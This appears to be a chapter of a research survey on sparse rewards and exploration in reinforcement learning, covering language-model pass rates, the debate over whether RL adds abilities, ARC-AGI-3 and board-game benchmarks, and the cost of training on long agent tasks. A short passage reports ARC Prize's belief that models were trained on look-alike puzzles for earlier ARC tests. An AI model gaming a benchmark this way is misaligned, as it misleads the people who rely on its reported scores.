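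That number predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned it. With 35 it was half of the runs, and with 80 it was nine in ten. The exact threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so 35 is not a constant of nature. But it gives an idea of how quickly the cost rises:

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups needed to expect 35 successful ones |
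|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 43 |
| 1% | 15% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | about 21,900 |

Success was nearly all or nothing. In one set of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine rules in 138 runs and for all nine in 53. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the original training games, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. Training in those runs even reduced the probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. A similar problem occurs in Pitfall when early penalties teach an agent to stand still.

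With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch, almost exactly as the count predicted. Dividing the attempts into smaller groups also helped. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, nine of ten runs succeeded, but only one did with the same number in groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little to the first.

These were tiny models in an artificial world. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that a model's relative test score was generally lower at training checkpoints where a larger share of problems had only wrong answers (a correlation of −0.86). This is weaker evidence, since a less capable model would also fail more problems. Pass rates just above zero are also troublesome. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the update is then very noisy because it depends on the one or two answers that happened to succeed.

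### Pretraining as the solution to exploration

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a model that chooses tokens at random will write a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts on average. Finding a reward at random in Montezuma's Revenge is much easier. Yet reinforcement learning works on language models, and the usual explanation is that they don't start out choosing tokens at random.

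Shunyu Yao's 2025 essay *The Second Half* divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers long worked mostly on the algorithm. Yao argues that the missing part was the priors, which pretraining on a huge amount of text finally supplied. Yao credits the success of reinforcement learning across many tasks to the combination of this pretraining, scale, and letting a model reason before it acts.

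DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in early 2025, is the standard example. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions, and the "zero" refers to this skipped step. The model had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, so it did not start from scratch as DQN did on Atari.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same "zero" setting. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B already solved 34.5% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems on its first try, so it had no trouble getting a first success in training. After training with GRPO on other problems, it solved 74.4%.

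Yue and colleagues agree that this prior knowledge makes exploration much easier, but they argue that it may also keep the model within the limits of what pretraining provided. During training, the model mostly produces the kinds of answer it already knows, and most answers outside that range are nonsense and earn no reward.

### Does the training add abilities?

To test this, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, usually between 128 and 1,024, both before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves. They ran this test on several model families, using problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

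The trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A longer training run on Qwen2.5-7B shows the two measures moving in opposite directions:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
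|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems and for 24 of 25 problems on an easier test. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, improved the model's results at every number of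 attempts.

The main reply was ProRL, an NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks. Its developers argued that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* describes a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on the same base model and reports average gains of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles, with one attempt per problem.

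*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Luck will change the result on some questions near the limit of what the models can solve, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

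Most of the new solutions were outside mathematics, and on a few puzzles the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. More often, the base model caught up. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised success on the first try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries. The higher first-try rate is a large improvement for anyone who wants one answer, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

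Smaller tests need careful reading. *What Broke & Why* calls its result on Qwen3-14B "decisive". Training raised the score with one attempt by 2.1 points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall would fit a drop from 20 to 19 problems out of 30. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that even a better score over many attempts can't prove that a model has kept its earlier abilities. Wu and colleagues found a case where the number of questions solved stayed at 12, although two of the solved questions had changed.

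### What the experiments of 2026 changed

It is hard to know what a commercial language model had already learned before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an invented language of letter replacements. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long word to a single target letter. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time, so the network had to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

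On the two hardest of five levels, the base network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning with only a final right-or-wrong reward, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step against the rules of the language and found that the network had learned valid shortcuts and kept reusing them. Qwen3-4B showed a similar result when it learned to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where step-by-step solutions did not fit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts.

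This is strong evidence against the view that training can only make complete solutions more frequent. The length limit created part of the gap, though, since the base network might have solved more problems the slow way if it had been allowed longer answers. The first successes in the letter game came from easier problems: 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve step by step, and training never used the two hardest levels. The network learned shortcuts on problems where it could already earn rewards, then applied them to problems it could not solve before.

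Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides were studying models in different states. A model may already produce complete solutions occasionally, and training then makes them common. Or it may know each step but be unable to combine them. As an example of the second state, Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned two functions, f and g, separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to calculate f(g(x)).

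Qu tested how far this goes with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw a problem that mixed them. Some of the models then studied 100 worked examples of mixed problems before reinforcement learning. These are the success rates on mixed problems with one attempt:

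| Model | Single operations only | After reinforcement learning | With 100 mixed examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Without the examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing, although they could already do both operations and the check was perfect. Before training, Gemma also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. But it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and from those rare successes it learned to solve almost half of the test problems.

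Larger models show the same dependence on the starting point. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. The model learned all ten physical mechanisms on which more than 10% of its initial answers were right, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% were right. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this limit.

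Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that training can go beyond sharpening the base model's existing abilities and build solutions that the base model practically never writes, provided that the model earns rewards on some of the problems along the way. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts a success would take than whether one is possible.

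### Methods for problems with a pass rate of zero

One solution is to train on easier versions first. *Frontier Learning* (2026) does this with a program that can generate puzzles at many settings. During training, the method keeps a list of settings that are neither trivial nor impossible for the model, and finds new ones by making small changes to them. On one task it scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baseline. The method needs a task that a program can vary in this way, and an easier version that uses the same skills as the hard one.

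Another method gives the model part of a known solution. Salimans and Chen started their Montezuma's Revenge agent near the end of a recording, and POPE, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a language model the first few steps of a solution as a hint. DeepLearning.AI's *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* describes how the model moves from guided to unguided problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts, and about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the model is given the first six steps, it succeeds once in 16 attempts, and 64% of groups contain a success. The method works only if what the model learns about the last four steps also helps when it isn't given the first six.

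Cai and colleagues used a small number of complete solutions. They let a model try each problem 256 times, then selected ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it. A teacher supplied structured solutions to these 20, and the model trained on them before training with GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five base models, this method raised success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. As in Video PreTraining, demonstrations made success common enough for the model to learn from rewards, although the starting model here had already learned far more.

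Rewarding correct steps can help when someone knows what the steps are. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had about a 0.5% chance of writing a target response, and training it with a reward for the complete response failed. With a reward for each correct part, the model learned to write the target response almost half of the time. On a reasoning task, the same change raised accuracy from about 10% to over 90%. These rewards require more information than an answer key contains, so they change how the task is checked as well as how the model is trained.

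An exploration bonus doesn't require a known solution. If the algorithm adds a bonus for unusual answers, the wrong answers in a group no longer all get the same reward, so their advantages are no longer all zero. But almost any long text is new, as is almost everything an agent meets in NetHack, and most unusual answers are still wrong. Rewarding novelty alone could easily teach a model to write strange answers.

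NVIDIA instead tried to keep its model's answers varied during training. It used a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, and loosened the limit on how quickly training could raise those tokens' probability. The higher temperature only delayed the loss of variety. Variety can also be superficial. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain of the next token on average while their final answers became more alike.

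### The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Any fixed limit on what AI can do has to be consistent with the open problems AI has since solved. By late November 2026, these included the Riemann hypothesis and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls the exponent a central mystery of algorithms since the late 1960s. A model could not have copied the solutions to these problems, because nobody had them.

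In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. They proposed that if such a polynomial has degree d and variance v, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. A variable's influence is how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture would imply that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

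The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of the run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Human experts have read and understood the proof.

The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, so the system did not have to invent everything it used. It still had to find a combination of ideas that specialists had missed for 17 years. It is unclear how much of that came from the model's training and how much from PSI's software. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he does not know what role the software played.

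Lean may have helped during the search as well as at the end. It can check intermediate results separately, so a system can keep each result it has proved and build on it, much as Go-Explore keeps the places it has reached. But Lean can't identify which intermediate results will lead to the proof. Proof checkers existed long before 2026, so a better check alone doesn't explain why the proof came when it did.

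PSI also needed only one success. A model in training has to succeed often enough to change its behavior, which took dozens of successful groups in the puzzle experiment. But one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem, even if every other attempt fails. A system with a tiny pass rate can therefore solve an open problem if it can make enough attempts and recognize the correct one.

The proof does not settle the dispute that Yue and colleagues began. They compared particular base models with the same models after training. Repeating that comparison here would require giving the Anthropic model's base version the same software and a similar number of attempts. A newer base model can also start with more knowledge, so a limit that held for one model may not apply to the next. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October,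 and he assumes that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI's system found within three days a proof that another leading lab's system had missed, and both systems could have used the same check.

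## Unfamiliar games: exploring without knowledge of the game

The language models that finished NetHack and Minecraft could remember advice from the large amount written about both games, and GPT-6 Astra could also read NetHack's source code. Models have no such help with a game that nobody has described. In March 2026 the best language models scored below 1% on a set of such games, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Models have improved less from practice at an obscure board game, even when they could consult the rulebook.

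### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 small puzzle games that test how well a player learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers avoided anything that resembled an existing game. Players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics.

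The game program recognizes a win immediately, so checking is easy, but the designers generally accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. The first level of each game is an easier introduction, and in one game random play wins it once in 355 tries. Ten members of the public also tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

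The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The official test also stops the AI once it has used five times as many actions as the median person, so trying everything is not a workable strategy.

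At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a 2025 preview competition, a much simpler system had scored 12.58% on three hidden games, though the scores are not directly comparable because the games were different. The system was a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It started with no information about other games, and its method resembles the novelty bonuses that helped on Montezuma's Revenge.

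Results on the 25 public games are poor evidence of exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that simple strategies, such as pressing one button repeatedly, worked on all of them. In July 2026 Tycho, a harness that could build and test a program simulating the game, scored 100% on the public set (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*), but developers can study those games in advance. Scores on the 55 "semi-private" games are more informative because ARC Prize does not publish these games and designed them to differ from the public ones.

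A harness that works on one game may fail on the next. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the model could read the screen and use the controls well enough, and that people had supplied the missing strategy.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

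The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but could not work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another pour the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together.

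The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and at other times the models misidentified the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Their knowledge of other games hurt their play because they used their actions to test rules that did not apply.

In a third type of failure, a model won a level but misunderstood how the game worked. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and got no further.

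This complicates the idea of a first success. Reinforcement learning usually needs many wins to change a policy much, but a language model playing a new game may draw a firm conclusion from just one. The check correctly showed that Opus 4.7 had solved the level, but not why.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, but seldom committed to any of them. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see its reasoning, so its behaviour in the scored games may have differed somewhat.

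### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of the September test on the semi-private games. ARC Prize used two harnesses. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before it answers, also varied:

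| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness allows the fairest comparison with GPT-5.5, so the rise from 0.43% to 62.7% must come mostly from the model. The gap between the two columns comes from the harness, since the model, the games and the check were the same. The effort setting made little difference with the second harness. GPT-6 Astra evidently lost a lot of information when it could keep only its notes. Go-Explore's archive had protected against a similar loss on Atari.

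GPT-6 Astra kept unusually exact notes. For each game it invented a shorthand, a little like algebra, to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps it planned to take. Unlike Opus 4.7, which had noticed single effects, it combined effects into rules it could plan from. These rules are a world model in the sense used for Dreamer, except that GPT-6 Astra wrote them in symbols after a few actions instead of training a network on millions of actions.

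In a separate test, the model could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the guards would walk. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened. A similar check could have helped Opus 4.7 when it misunderstood the click.

With the harness that preserves reasoning, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median tested human who completed the level. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Models that understand a game generally play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

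The model needed a lot of computation for each action. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. A player can replace trial and error with reasoning in these games because a few well-chosen actions reveal most of the rules.

### A rulebook and many rounds of practice

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose it to test AI models because few people write about it online and it needs little spatial reasoning. The models receive the rulebook, a card database and a map, so they know the rules but have to find a good strategy themselves. They play the opening of the game repeatedly, may take notes, and are told that only the last playthroughs count.

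Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that AI models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. An experienced player completed 20 of 21 objectives, far more than any model. The models completed some objectives from the beginning and probably did better in their first games than many new players would, so sparse reward was not the obstacle.

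The models managed fatigue poorly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a tired player has less time to complete objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. The player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used the same type in all of them. A run of 30 playthroughs includes only 24 for practice, so even a model that tried a new type each time could not have tested all 32. It would have to judge from the cards which decks were worth trying.

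The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide. A later, more specific guide helped more. Epoch AI interpreted the July results as a sign that models are still limited by what their training covered.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, however, frontier models have on average played better than the median human and occasionally as well as the best, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* as it stood in early December 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people for the human comparison, and 13 stayed in the study. The best human score was 21 out of 21.

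A model with a high score may have played well from the start rather than learned from practice. Epoch AI therefore compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. So models can now learn from practice at this game, but most improve only modestly. Epoch AI stopped using runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice made little difference.

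GPT-6 Astra also found a powerful strategy that used one card to avoid most of the problems of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the card the same way, but earlier models had played it without exploiting its full value. Epoch AI then banned the card to test broader learning, and the model's published score comes from a version of the game without it.

### Learning one game from scratch

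Agents trained from scratch have no knowledge of other games to rely on. Two projects in 2026 show how far they can get with enough practice.

Craftax is a fast game for AI research that combines the tool-making of Minecraft with a dungeon like NetHack's. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built it because existing research games were either too slow or too simple. On an easier version of the game, PPO, the standard algorithm that never found a diamond in Minecraft, reached 90% of the best possible reward after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

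Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained an agent with PPO on the full game for 20 billion steps, 200 times as many as the 100 million in PPO's Minecraft run. The agent earned 71% of the maximum reward and learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level.

The rewards in Craftax are fairly dense. The game has 67 achievements, from waking up to killing the final boss, and the agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps to see which achievements it would unlock by chance. It unlocked 14. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. If training episodes were 10,000 steps long, 20 billion steps would be two million episodes, and even an agent that never improved would enter the dungeon in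 about 8,000 of them.

The untrained network never unlocked the other 53 achievements. Some may be too rare to appear in 1,000 episodes, but many depend on earlier achievements, so the agent has to learn the easy ones before it can reach the harder ones. Cornelisse also calls this reachability, and asks which new achievements a policy is likely to find after each update. The designers' list of achievements helps the agent in the same way as the milestone rewards on the way to a Minecraft diamond.

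In Slay the Spire, the player gets evidence of success much less often. In this card game, the player fights a series of monsters, adds cards to a deck between fights, and loses everything if they die. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty. Its network started with almost no knowledge of the game and trained on 13.8 million games, which took about a month on one desktop computer. The network learned from the outcomes of its games, but 8e9f also discusses reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, so a final win may not have been the only signal.

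Amber Eye also searches ahead, as the chess program AlphaZero does, and examines about 262,000 positions before each move. This lets it try out a line of play without risking the real game. Unlike the NetHack programs that searched for lucky dice rolls, it has no advance information about random events.

Language models know a good deal about Slay the Spire because the game is popular. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best of them win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The tests of Amber Eye and the language models may not use identical rules, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that millions of practice games and a deep search can help more than general knowledge. However, Amber Eye's practice taught it only one game, and it would have to start again on any game in ARC-AGI-3.

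### Is exploration a general skill?

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. This resembles verifier's law with an added knowledge requirement. ARC-AGI-3 provides the feedback but withholds knowledge of the particular game, and the first scores fitted the argument well. GPT-6 Astra's scores do not fit a strict version of it, because the model worked out how to win unfamiliar games, usually in fewer actions than a person, without first being trained on them.

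That is good evidence for a general skill of exploring, but the games suit a player who experiments. They contain no random events, every action has a visible result, and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves. In Earthborne Rangers, a player may need several hours to find out that a deck was a bad choice, and luck can obscure this. The models gained less from practice in that game, which suggests that they explore much better when they get quick feedback on each guess. ARC Prize also cautions that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

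GPT-6 Astra may also have practised on similar games, and its scores can't rule this out. The foundation believes that models practised this way for the two earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the ARC colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones, which could produce millions of examples. A model trained this way would still have had to work out the rules of each semi-private game, but it would have learned how to do so from many earlier successes on games that were easier to win.

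## Long agent tasks that rarely succeed: what they mean for forecasts

AI companies want agents to do work that would take a person days or weeks, such as writing a large program or running a research project. Programs can check some of this work, but an agent may run for hours before there is anything to check. Two essays from 2025 argue that training on such tasks will be slow. If the essays are right, a forecaster who considers only whether a task can be checked will expect progress on long tasks too soon.

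### One result per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a language model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text and then sees the correct one. Ord estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a single right-or-wrong result, which supplies at most 1 bit.

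Reasoning models were already writing more than 10,000 tokens per hard mathematics problem in 2025, so the reward provided less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half use a million tokens per attempt. The reward would then provide about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model needs more computing to write a token than to read one, which widens the gap.

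The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out the same year that most results carry much less than 1 bit. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.011 bits at 0.1%. A success at 0.1% would be a surprise worth about 10 bits, but 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.001 bits.

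Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% would then take about as much compute as going from 1% to 10%. A learner that started near zero would spend most of its training on results that carry almost no information.

### How the costs multiply

Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in every hour, and costs $5 an hour.

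| Task length | Chance of success | Cost of one attempt | Expected cost of a first success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $5 | $10 | 1 bit |
| 2 hours | 25% | $10 | $40 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 hours | 3.1% | $25 | $800 | 0.20 bits |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | $50 | about $50,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 20 hours | 0.0001% | $100 | about $100 million | 0.00002 bits |

The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success, so at $50 per attempt and a 0.1% chance, it is $50,000. This is an average, and a developer who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of no success. To be 95% sure of at least one, the developer would need to budget for about 3,000 attempts, or $150,000.

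Training usually needs more than one success. In the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, half of the runs learned a rare behaviour when about 35 groups of attempts contained a success. With a pass rate of 0.1% and groups of 16, getting 35 such groups takes about 35,000 attempts, or $1.8 million at $50 each. With a pass rate of 50%, it takes 560 attempts and $28,000. The figure of 35 comes from tiny models, so these sums only illustrate how the cost grows as the pass rate falls.

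### Does success really fall this fast?

The last rows of the table depend heavily on the assumption that every hour is equally risky. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. It estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
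|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The October figure would fall from 46% to 21%, and the March figure from 23% to 5%. The agents did much better on the longer tasks. In October, doubling the length cut the odds of success by only about 37%. If the odds kept falling at that rate, agents would complete about 8% of tasks that take a person 64 to 128 hours, and a first success would take about 13 attempts.

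That extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably keep for themselves the long tasks that don't suit agents. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate, as The Rundown AI notes.

An average success rate of 35% could mean that agents complete every task about a third of the time, or that they always complete about a third of the tasks and never complete the others. In the first case, the tasks would be excellent training material. In the second, repeated attempts would teach the agents nothing, because all the attempts at any one task would have the same result.

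People also rescue some attempts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. One well-timed correction can let an agent finish work that it would rarely finish alone.

### Ways to make success less rare

Partial credit can give a learner more than 1 bit of information per attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including newer ones, and none met Epoch AI's standard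 for employees. A reward given only for meeting that standard would give a learner much less information than the points do.

Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten in only 1.3% of attempts, so a pass-or-fail result gives about 0.1 bits of information, while marking each requirement separately gives about 9.3 bits. Ord accepts that partial credit could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Someone also has to write and apply the marking scheme, and Hong and colleagues found that grading real work took more effort than grading most benchmarks.

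Developers can also begin with shorter tasks. Patel notes that the order of the material matters little in pretraining but is often essential in reinforcement learning, because it can keep the pass rate in the useful range. Playing against an equally strong opponent keeps it there automatically, since each side wins about half of the games. If skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, a model that begins with short tasks needs fewer attempts to get its first success on a long task than one that begins with the long task. The letter-replacement experiment described earlier gives some evidence that skills can carry over.

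Ord expects less of this to carry over. He thinks reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill, and recalls that DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. GPT-6 Astra's results on NetHack and unfamiliar puzzle games count somewhat against this view, although they also draw on pretraining, which the Atari agents did not have.

Using a better starting model reduces the cost of a first success the most. In the example above, a first success on a ten-hour task costs about $50,000 for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks. For an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks, the chance of success on the same task, with the same check, rises to 3.1% and the cost falls to $1,600. For one that completes half of all four-hour tasks, the chance is 18% and the cost is about $280. A developer facing a pass rate of 0.1% may therefore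 do better to wait for the next model than to pay for thousands of failures.

The 1-bit limit applies only to what the agent learns from the reward. The agent also sees error messages, test results and the effects of its actions. Patel compares this with an entrepreneur, who learns far more from running a company than whether it succeeded. The NetHack agents that kept searchable logs learned from lost games in a similar way.

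### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half of the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

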